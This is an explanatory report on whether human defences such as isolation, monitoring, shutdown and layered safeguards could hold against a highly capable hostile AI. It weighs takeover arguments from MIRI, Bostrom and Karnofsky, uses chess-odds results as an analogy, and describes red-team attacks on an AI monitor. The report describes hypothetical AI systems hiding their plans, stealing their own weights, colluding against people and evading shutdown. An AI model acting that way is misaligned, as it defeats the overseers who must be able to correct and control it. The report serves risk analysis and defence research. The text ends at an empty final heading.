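# Whether human defences could hold against a highly capable hostile AI

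## What the claim says

Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about whether human defences could hold against a highly capable hostile AI. Some hold that a sufficiently capable AI, if it worked against people, would find a combination of tactics that gets past every defence they can put up. Critics answer that besides intelligence, an attacker needs access and time, which defenders can withhold. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, gives a full statement of the pessimistic case. MIRI concludes that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build such systems at all. Someone with more confidence in the defences would work on building those instead.

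An adversarial model is an AI system that works against the people trying to restrain it, whatever the reason. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective or a harmful user can make an AI dangerous without any malice on its part. A defender is any person, company, government or trusted AI system that tries to prevent or stop an attack. A layer is one protective measure that an attack must get past. Defence in depth means using several layers, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Every layer has failure modes, which are conditions under which it is liable to fail.

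Subversion means defeating people's control over systems or institutions, whether by open force or by hidden or indirect means, and it varies widely in scale. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions of lost control. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen to one company with one model in one afternoon. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people have no clear path to regaining it. An adversarial model "wins" here when its subversion meets the stricter definition.

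### The defences and their assumptions

Isolation cuts an AI off from networks, machinery and people. It depends on the owners keeping the AI sealed, even though a sealed AI is of little use to them. MIRI grants that burying the computers deep in the ground, with no connections and no human contact, would keep the AI from doing harm. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that developers won't keep an AI isolated, in a section of the book's online supplement titled *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*

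Monitoring means that people or other programs watch what an AI writes and does. It depends on an attack leaving signs the watchers can recognise, and on the alarm reaching someone with the power to act on it.

Shutdown means cutting off an AI's power, computing or permissions. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the simple version assumes that defenders notice the danger in time, that the activity sits on components they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. The second assumption is already doubtful for large systems, which run across many computers and so have "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Under the procedure OpenAI described publicly that year, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A 2024 proposal from the Center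 for a New American Security, a think tank, would build the switch into the chips, which would run only with a valid licence. That works only if every country with access to such chips takes part.

Approval by several people means that more than one reviewer must agree before an AI takes a consequential action. This relies on the reviewers not all making the same mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of checks alone gives little assurance, since checks that share a data source or a mistaken belief may fail together. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event or weakness disables several checks at once. Reviewers also need the time and competence to judge a request, and must be able to refuse it in practice.

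Hardened infrastructure makes likely targets, such as company servers and biological laboratories, more difficult to break into or misuse. Defenders assume they can find the weak points before an attacker does. Defensive AI uses other AI systems to watch for attacks, repair flaws and help with the response. Here defenders assume that these systems can keep up with the attacker and will stay on the human side.

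### Two readings of "every defence"

The sentence "a sufficiently capable AI would beat every defence" has two meanings, and they differ greatly in strength. Let *D* be the collection of defences that people could put up, each member *d* being a complete set of layers, and let *A* be the collection of attacks open to the AI. The sentence might mean

- for every *d* in *D* there is some *a* in *A* such that *a* beats *d* (a tailored attack), or
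- there is some *a* in *A* such that, for every *d* in *D*, *a* beats *d* (a master key).

A building with two doors and one guard shows the gap between them.

| | Guard at the front door | Guard at the back door |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder tries the front | stopped | gets in |
| Intruder tries the back | gets in | stopped |

Wherever the guard stands, some way in succeeds, so a tailored attack always exists, but no single way in succeeds against both postings, so there is no master key. A master key would count as a tailored attack against every defence, but the table shows that every defence can have a tailored attack without a master key existing. The tailored reading is therefore a much weaker claim, and much easier to believe.

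The tailored reading is also harder to refute. To refute the master-key reading, a critic only has to name, for each attack, a defence that would have stopped it. Readers usually reply to a takeover scenario in this way, by naming a precaution that would have foiled it. That reply doesn't refute the tailored reading, because the AI would have chosen another attack if the precaution had been in place. To refute the tailored reading, a critic has to identify one complete set of defences that no attack available to the AI can beat.

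A test at the AI company Anthropic is a small, real example. Axios reports that the company ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks against its own AI monitor in ten trials. The monitor missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. So winning attacks existed against that monitor on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have patches. A patched system is a different *d*, so an attack that beat the old system may fail against it.

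MIRI's argument requires only the tailored reading. MIRI argues that nobody can predict specifically what a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) would do, and that it could prepare many approaches at once, of which only one has to work. This requires an adaptive attacker, one that studies the defences and chooses its method accordingly, but not a single method that works against everything (a master key). A tailored attack depends on knowing or guessing what the defences are, which a master key would not.

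Two loose ends remain before the claim is exact. One is the content of *D*. If the buried computer belongs to it, the tailored reading is false at once, by MIRI's own admission. The claim has to concern defences that people could build and keep running around an AI they still put to use. The other is the phrase "sufficiently capable". If it means "capable enough to win", the claim is true by definition and tells nobody anything. The capability gap, meaning how far the attacker's abilities exceed those of the defenders together with their tools, has to be fixed beforehand and in other terms. With both repairs the claim runs:

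The claim is that an AI more capable than people by a stated margin could, through some combination of actions, defeat any defences they could build and maintain while still using it, and leave them no clear way to regain control.

### From an available attack to a victory

Even this exact version asserts only that a winning combination exists. A safe with a six-digit code also has a winning combination. A burglar who does not know it, and who needs ten seconds for each try, would take about 116 days to go through all million codes. If a watchman comes by every hour, the burglar gets 360 tries between visits, a chance of roughly one in 2,800. For the practical conclusion, that the AI would actually win, four things have to be true:

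1. Existence: some combination of actions would beat the defences in place.
2. Discovery: the AI can find that combination with the information it has or can get.
3. Execution: the AI can carry it out, given the access, resources and helpers it can obtain.
4. Timing: it finishes before the defenders respond effectively.

The conclusion needs all four to be true together, so denying any one of them blocks it. The chance that all four are true also cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. Someone who gives timing one chance in ten cannot consistently give the AI's victory more than that, however certain the other three seem. But blocking a step in one plan does not block it in another, so a denial that settles the matter has to cover every plan the AI might try. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each stage of a catastrophe, and add that analysts must also look at alternative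 routes and shared vulnerabilities.

Critics have concentrated on execution and timing. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and later starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that tighter security at the AI company could have obstructed the theft, and tighter security at biological laboratories could have obstructed the pandemic. By the argument above, these objections to execution do not refute the tailored reading, since Sable might have taken another route, but Yudkowsky and Soares do need to explain why another route would have been open.

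*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, before it was in charge. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until it is too late to respond. But OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. This is a company's judgement in hindsight about agents much weaker than the ones in dispute, though it does show that some attacks leave time to respond. Defenders can also respond faster by using automatic limits, which can halt an activity before anyone understands what is wrong.

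MIRI remarks that only one approach has to work. This makes discovery easier for an AI that can try many plans, because it need not know in advance which one will succeed. But a failed attempt can alert the defenders, which may offset that advantage by making timing harder, unless the failures go unnoticed or the AI makes all its attempts at once.

The answer is less contested for present systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judged that evidence of capabilities that could undermine human control was growing, but that these capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities would develop into that risk. The claim is about future systems, and most of the evidence for or against it is indirect.

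### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" he thought most useful to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. In his scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and only then acts openly. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with superpowers in strategy and research has therefore almost won by definition, and the doubtful part is whether any AI would get that far ahead.

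Holden Karnofsky removed this dependence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He assumed AI with roughly human abilities and based his argument on how many copies could run. If training such a system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought that if these copies coordinated against people, they could find property and servers safe from shutdown and build up from there. His version requires a smaller gap in ability but a great deal of coordination, and it assumes that people would supply the hardware.

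In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares again considered an AI far above human level, which exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". Kraus recounts that they compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison shifts attention from abilities people can list to methods they cannot yet imagine, which makes the claim that such methods exist easier to accept but harder to check.

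### Whether it could win and whether it would try

MIRI separates the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to disempower humanity from the claim that it would be able to. Either could be true without the other, and this report considers only the second. The distinction is an old one in this debate. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considered only what would follow. He left the question of motive to a companion essay, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*.

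Some writers infer hostility from capability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a line of thought in which people and future AI systems are adversaries because the systems will be smarter. Greater intelligence alone does not give a system a reason to attack, so this inference needs a separate argument about goals.

Whether human defences could hold can't be fully separated from what AI systems want, because the defenders' strength depends on which AI systems side with them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these AI helpers to collude with one another and exclude people. Kraus replies that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. An estimate of whether one adversarial model could win therefore has to include an assumption about how many other models are adversarial.

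### Two hard cases

Suppose that an AI wins only because the defenders had a working monitor but never switched it on. The defence failed, but whether this supports the claim depends on why the monitor was off. If the operators forgot it or wanted to save money, the AI beat weaker defences than people could have run, which does not show that it would beat the stronger ones. If the AI talked the operators out of using the monitor, disabling it was part of the attack, and the case supports the claim. If the monitor could not run without making the AI useless, it was not one of the defences the claim covers.

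Much of Sable's success depends on careless defenders. Kraus notes that the fictional developers do no real safety testing and that their world has no meaningful AI regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that real companies behave like this, and MIRI does doubt that clear evidence of danger would produce the political will to stop. They may be right, and losing through carelessness would be just as deadly. But that is a prediction about how defenders will behave, and better conduct could prove it wrong. The claim that no available defence would hold is different and bleaker, because it implies that careful defenders would lose too.

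The other case is an AI that gains power because people openly grant it authority. A government might publicly and lawfully hand its budget to an AI system. If the government can take the budget back, nobody has lost control and no attack has taken place. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly ask whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, not just whether they keep a nominal right to do so. If the AI obstructs an attempt to take the budget back, or if it obtained the authority by deception, it is an adversarial model engaged in subversion, and its success counts towards the claim.

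The attempt might also fail with no adversary involved, because the officials who knew how to run a budget retired years ago. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes similar losses across a whole society, including a culture that AI systems produce largely for one another and that people can no longer follow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Such an outcome could be as bad as a takeover, but it falls outside the claim because no attacker is trying to get past the defences.

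The two kinds of loss may be hard to tell apart in practice. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" before it strikes. An AI following that course would accept each new responsibility and carry it out well, but so would an AI with no such plan, and the two may behave the same way until somebody tries to take the authority back.

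## Why a stronger planner might win by means nobody foresaw

Doubters often ask how an AI would defeat humanity. Many people who believe one could do so don't name a method, and they have an argument for this. Yudkowsky gave an early version in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He could not guess which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against an ordinary grandmaster, but he could predict that Kasparov would win, and a draw or a loss would have counted against that prediction. He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently expects to arrive. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the streets.

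In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. Predicting its moves would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. They likewise expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

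As an argument about hostile AI, this has four premises:

1. A planner that is far better than its opponent at some contest will probably win, even if the opponent cannot predict how.
2. An opponent's failure to name the winning method is therefore little or no evidence that there is none.
3. A sufficiently capable AI would be far better than people at gaining and keeping control.
4. People's head start in resources would not make up for the difference.

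A failed search for a winning method is strong evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose someone gives even odds that a method exists, then looks for one and finds nothing. Her estimate should fall from 50% to about 9% if she had a 90% chance of finding any method that existed, but only to about 49% if she had a 5% chance. Someone looking for a forced win at noughts and crosses is in the first case. People trying to out-think a superintelligence are presumably closer to the second, so their failure to find a method is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

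This answers an objection but gives no reason to believe that a winning method exists. Yudkowsky's airport story assumes that a road leads to the airport. If the only bridge is down, even the best driver in the city will not get there. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a chess position that White cannot win with any amount of skill. White has extra pieces, but they can accomplish nothing because Black can keep moving the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish still rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw, so a program far better than any human can misjudge a position that a human understands at once. Mathematics sets comparable limits on some attacks against computers.

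### How much a gap in skill is worth

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 400-point gap gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An 800-point gap gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's points to the weaker player's by ten.

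The blogger titotal, who puts his own chess rating at about 1100, calculates his odds against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, and the Elo formula gave him one chance in 1.3 million. He warns that such estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large, and thinks his real chances were worse.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI could win with a much smaller advantage, by being slightly but consistently better than people at most things. Its example is the video game Dota 2. By the essay's rough estimate, every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so a lead of eight such steps gives odds of 6,561 to 1. But that is a lead of 12,000 points, which is not slight. A slight advantage takes many contests to have much effect. A player who wins 55% of games, equivalent to a lead of about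 35 Elo points, wins the majority of a 101-game series about 84% of the time. An AI relying on an edge like that would have to fight people many times, and they would have many chances to notice.

Nobody can put an Elo rating on the ability to take over a society, because ratings come from the results of many games. The case for a large gap between AI and humans rests on how AI has developed in other areas. MIRI points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn who won each game, while an AI attempting a takeover would get little practice of that kind.

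### When the stronger side starts with less

The claim that resources would not save the weaker side can be tested, at least in chess. A strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some pieces. titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish at full strength. He lost only one game in ten when it started without its queen and won about half when it started without its two bishops, but he needed about 50 games to win one when it started without a rook.

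In these games titotal tried to avoid gross errors and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He began the queen games with 39 points of material against 30, on the usual count of nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would have left him with 27 against 18, raising his lead from 30% to 50% and leaving the program fewer pieces to trick him with. He argues from this that an amateur can expect to win if he starts with an extra queen. He is replying to Robert Miles, who has compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

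The grandmaster David Smerdon won in much the same way when he played the engine Komodo in 2020. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that Komodo's rating was about 900 points above his, enough for it to score 99.5 points in 100 ordinary games. With an extra knight, he beat it 5–1. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores a share E of the points has a rating lead of 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)), which is about 280 points for a 5–1 score. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 points to him, though six games are a small sample. He lost the first game after quickly blundering away the extra piece. Afterwards he exchanged queens early, even when that meant giving up a pawn, and chose openings that blocked the centre and left Komodo little scope for tactics.

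The record up to 2020 favours the defenders, but the engines have since improved. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, won six games against the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, lost two and drew two. By December the engine had a new network trained for odds games. Against it, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Aleksandr Lenderman did worse in an unofficial match with 15 minutes a game, winning two, losing 14 and drawing two.

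The new network was better at exploiting human error. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a knight down, it judges nearly every move to be losing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games that the public played against the engine, explains that the engine's developers trained the odds version with a model of how people play. It can therefore choose moves that people tend to answer badly. A handicap that was decisive in March was no longer decisive by December, although the human players were no weaker. Similarly, a margin of safety measured against one attacker may be useless against another that has studied the defenders' habits.

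Several sources report results from later matches. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes reports by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the engine. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* cover the games of Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world. The project published *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

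| Human side | Head start | Time per player | Human score – engine score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 4.5 – 3.5 | Blass |
| Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 0.5 – 8.5 | Blass |
| Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2 – 14 | McShane |
| Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 4.5 – 9.5 | Kaufman |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 9 – 22 | Leela Chess Zero |
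| Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 20 – 14 | Leela Chess Zero |

Nakamura's two points out of sixteen were a good result. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version and won none. Even a queen is no longer a safe lead when the human has to move fast. At one minute a game, the queenless engine had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings above 3000, by Kaufman's count in the forum thread. titotal's easy wins depended on his opponent being Stockfish, which nobody had trained to play odds games.

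The time allowed for each game explains much of the table. Benjamin, rated 2473, narrowly won with an hour per game, while Caruana, the world number two, scored half a point in nine games with three minutes. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated the effect from games at rook odds. In slower games in Jerusalem, the engine scored 22 points out of 31 against players whose ratings averaged 2166. By the Elo formula, that puts it 155 points above them, at 2321. In fast games against top-50 grandmasters, who averaged 2714, it performed at 2909. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 points to the humans, enough to multiply their odds about thirtyfold.

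Defenders who can slow events down may therefore keep a lead that they would lose if rushed. But an AI might be faster than they are. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This leaves room for an AI to think much faster than a person, though not necessarily ten million times faster.

Having a long time to think didn't make the humans safe in Jerusalem either. Nobody won there with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. The engine kept the games complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The five human wins came from players who simplified their games, as Smerdon had.

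These results may make either the engine or the humans look stronger than they are, depending on what one wants to infer. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that in casual online games, people who start winning move on to something harder while those who lose keep trying, and that many copy the engine's quick pace, which hurts their play. The rules of the arranged matches bias the comparison the other way, because they forbade the humans to use a chess program. A human with an extra knight and a copy of Stockfish would surely win by letting Stockfish choose the moves. Real defenders would have AI tools, and titotal thinks that a less intelligent AI under human control might help people to beat a much more intelligent one. There is also the question of whether defenders could trust such tools, which does not arise with chess programs.

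Xiong's win is only partly reassuring. He lost on his first day, came back, and became the only challenger to finish ahead at queen-for-knight odds, after earlier practice against the queenless version. People can learn to beat a stronger opponent, but he had 34 games to learn in, and losing did him no harm.

### From the chessboard to the world

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing modern weapons. Unlike a losing chess player, who knows the rules and can see every piece, the cavalry would not know what a radio or a guided missile was, so they could not have listed the moves that would defeat them. In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win in the same way, by using science that people have not yet discovered.

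Comparing a hostile AI to a modern army facing cavalry assumes that the AI has already built what it needs. The modern army's firepower came from two centuries of experiments and factories, not from thinking harder than the cavalry. A modern officer who arrived in 1825 with only her knowledge would probably lose to the cavalry at first, though she might win in twenty years if she had the use of a steelworks. Much of the disagreement is about how long an AI would take to build what it needs.

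Kraus doubts that an AI could develop new technology quickly, especially if it were only moderately better than people. Experiments take time, and inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories could remain hard even for a very intelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could replace many experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainties. It could also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that all this could save a great deal of time, but neither side has good figures for how much. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how much time and what resources a very capable AI would need to develop a particular technology.

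The room for surprise probably also varies by field. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that they would already have at least considered any power source a superintelligence built, even a fusion plant. The cavalry, by contrast, would not have considered most of the weapons in a modern arsenal. But energy is a favourable example, and the same claim would be harder to defend for biology or the human mind.

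There are also outcomes that nobody can predict, however intelligent. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala discusses this objection and cites Lawrence's argument that uncertainty about the future can grow so fast that more computing power hardly helps. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A plan that depends on how millions of people will behave next month may face this kind of limit.

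An attacker doesn't always need a long forecast, however. Yudkowsky's friend can reach the airport without knowing where the traffic will be, because he can change his route when he meets it. An AI could also correct its plan along the way, or prefer plans that work under many conditions. The defenders would be no better at forecasting than the AI. The objection therefore counts much more against a long secret plan that has to unfold exactly as intended than against a flexible one. But to correct its plan, the AI has to observe what is happening and act again, and each further action gives somebody another chance to notice.

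titotal lists further ways in which the world differs from a chess game. It contains secrets, many more possible strategies, new technology and people who change sides, and he thinks all of these favour the more intelligent party. Against that, the difference in resources could be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for its electricity and computers. A commenter on his essay objects to the words "if people discovered", since a clever AI would not reveal itself at its weakest moment. Both could be right. A chess player at least knows that a game has begun, and much of the value of the human head start depends on people knowing it too.

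Yudkowsky's conditions for predicting the winner are harder to meet here. In his example, the friend had to know the streets. Nobody has complete knowledge of human society, and an AI could not deduce from general intelligence whether a particular company keeps an offline backup or whether a particular official will refuse an order. It would need access to find out.

Kraus remarks that intelligence is not the same as power, and he suggests ways of withholding access beyond the tighter security he recommends for companies and laboratories. Cheap, fast language models could continuously review a more capable AI's memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice. He also expects that by the time a superintelligence exists, it may share the world with billions of other competent AI agents, many of which would have reasons to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect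 those agents to side with one another against people. They could also answer that an intelligent system can acquire power by earning money, persuading people or being useful enough that people hand it over. That is a fair reply, but it means the AI must spend time acquiring power before it can use it, and people can still refuse during that time.

### Enough copies instead of genius

Karnofsky shortens that period by supposing that people hand over much of the power in the ordinary course of business. His 2022 Cold Takes essay describes several hundred million AI copies, each about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one. The AIs have no great advantage in skill and win because there are so many of them. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another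 planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would worry about that even if the aliens were no cleverer than humans.

His figure depends on several assumptions. He assumed that the first such AI would arrive around 2036 and that training it would take 10^30 operations, ten times his source's central estimate of the computing power that would be available by then. He put the computing power needed to run a copy at a tenth of the same source's central estimate. He also assumed that the developer could use all its training hardware to run copies. He called the resulting figure a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more efficiently.

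The training figure now looks reachable sooner than he supposed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would take 5.7 years to increase it ten-thousandfold, reaching 10^30 operations around the end of 2030.

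Estimates of the number of copies have also moved towards his. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) counted about 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, produced by the company's models each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, which makes the models' output equivalent to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for software tasks that take a person a working day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, covering only work that AI could already do.

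A year later Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarised a broader estimate, that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. That estimate covers hardware worldwide, whereas Karnofsky imagined one developer's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI hardware at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. A company with that share of the agents would have roughly 3 to 26 million. Some forecasts for single companies go higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading developer will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, suggests perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reaches human level.

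In 2026 no single company yet has the hardware to run Karnofsky's population, but that is no longer a remote prospect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, and three years at that rate would multiply it almost a hundredfold. Karnofsky's 2022 essay also assumes that each copy can match a human remote worker. When Epoch AI made its 2025 estimate, it cautioned that AI systems could not yet do all the tasks that people can, and so could not fully replace them.

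Running many copies of an AI may also help less than it seems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that two research teams may make the same discovery, whereas doubling the number of factories can always double the output of goods. Copies of a single model seem especially prone to this duplication, because they have learned the same things and are likely to try the same ideas. Duplication weakens any plan that depends on rapid invention. It matters less for a plan to earn money and run servers, where a second worker who does the same thing as the first is still useful.

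Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, and that people could attack the few places where most of them ran if their hostility became obvious. He therefore supposes that the AIs would behave well until they could act together, as rebels in a civil war wait until they see a real chance. That would require remarkable discipline, because if each of 100 million copies had one chance in a million of giving the plan away, people should expect about a hundred warnings. Karnofsky expects AI systems to cause scattered incidents, but he doubts that these would make the world stop using AI.

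## How layered defences work, and how they fail together

Defenders who cannot predict an attack can still put several obstacles in its way. This defence in depth gives more protection if the layers fail for different reasons.

### From fortifications to AI companies

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military. An army that defends in depth keeps further positions behind its front line, so that an attacker who breaks through loses time and strength before reaching the next one. Nuclear engineers borrowed the idea to make disaster unlikely. They seal the fuel in metal tubes, put the tubes in a steel vessel and put the vessel in a containment building, so that a large release of radioactive material requires every barrier to fail. Defenders against a hostile AI would want layers that both delay an attack and make disaster unlikely.

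Other industries use layered defence under other names. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists several, including the "web of prevention" in biosecurity, and quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose definition includes "redundant and diverse key safety functions". Redundancy means having a second system that can do the job if the first fails. Diversity means the second system works differently, so whatever stops the first is less likely to stop the second.

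The best-known picture of layered defences is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In real organisations the holes open, close and move. Some come from a slip at the moment of the accident, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others come from decisions that designers or managers made long before, and may go unnoticed until something else goes wrong.

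In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against people using its models to make weapons of mass destruction. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists layers such as retraining the model to avoid harmful topics, filtering questions and answers, and restricting access to the most capable versions. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Their traffic lacked a layer it was supposed to have for eleven months, and the gap went unnoticed for a long time.

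AI companies now describe their safety work in these terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* names defence in depth as a core principle, borrowed from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that had worked around its restrictions, rebuilt the safeguards "around defense in depth", and then restored limited access.

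In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against a model with harmful goals. The first tries to train a model without such goals. The second limits the damage if training fails, by treating the model as an untrusted insider. They also want the people who test safeguards against misuse to be separate from the people who build them, because a single team may have the same blind spots in both jobs. They plan only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

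The official international reports on AI safety also recommend layers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe four in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published that November: training methods, safeguards on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider all current techniques flawed but expect a combination to protect much better. These reports usually illustrate the idea with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together give protection that none of them gives alone.

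The original *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, was more guarded, warning that methods like defence in depth "are unlikely to be sufficient on their own". This was because layers address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use but do not generally deal with systemic risks, such as whole industries depending on a few AI companies. The warning was not about hostile AI, since the report counted loss of human control as a malfunction, which layers are supposed to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was milder, remarking that layers may play less of a role against systemic risks. Both editions define defence in depth as the use of independent layers, and independence is the hardest part to achieve.

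### What another layer is worth

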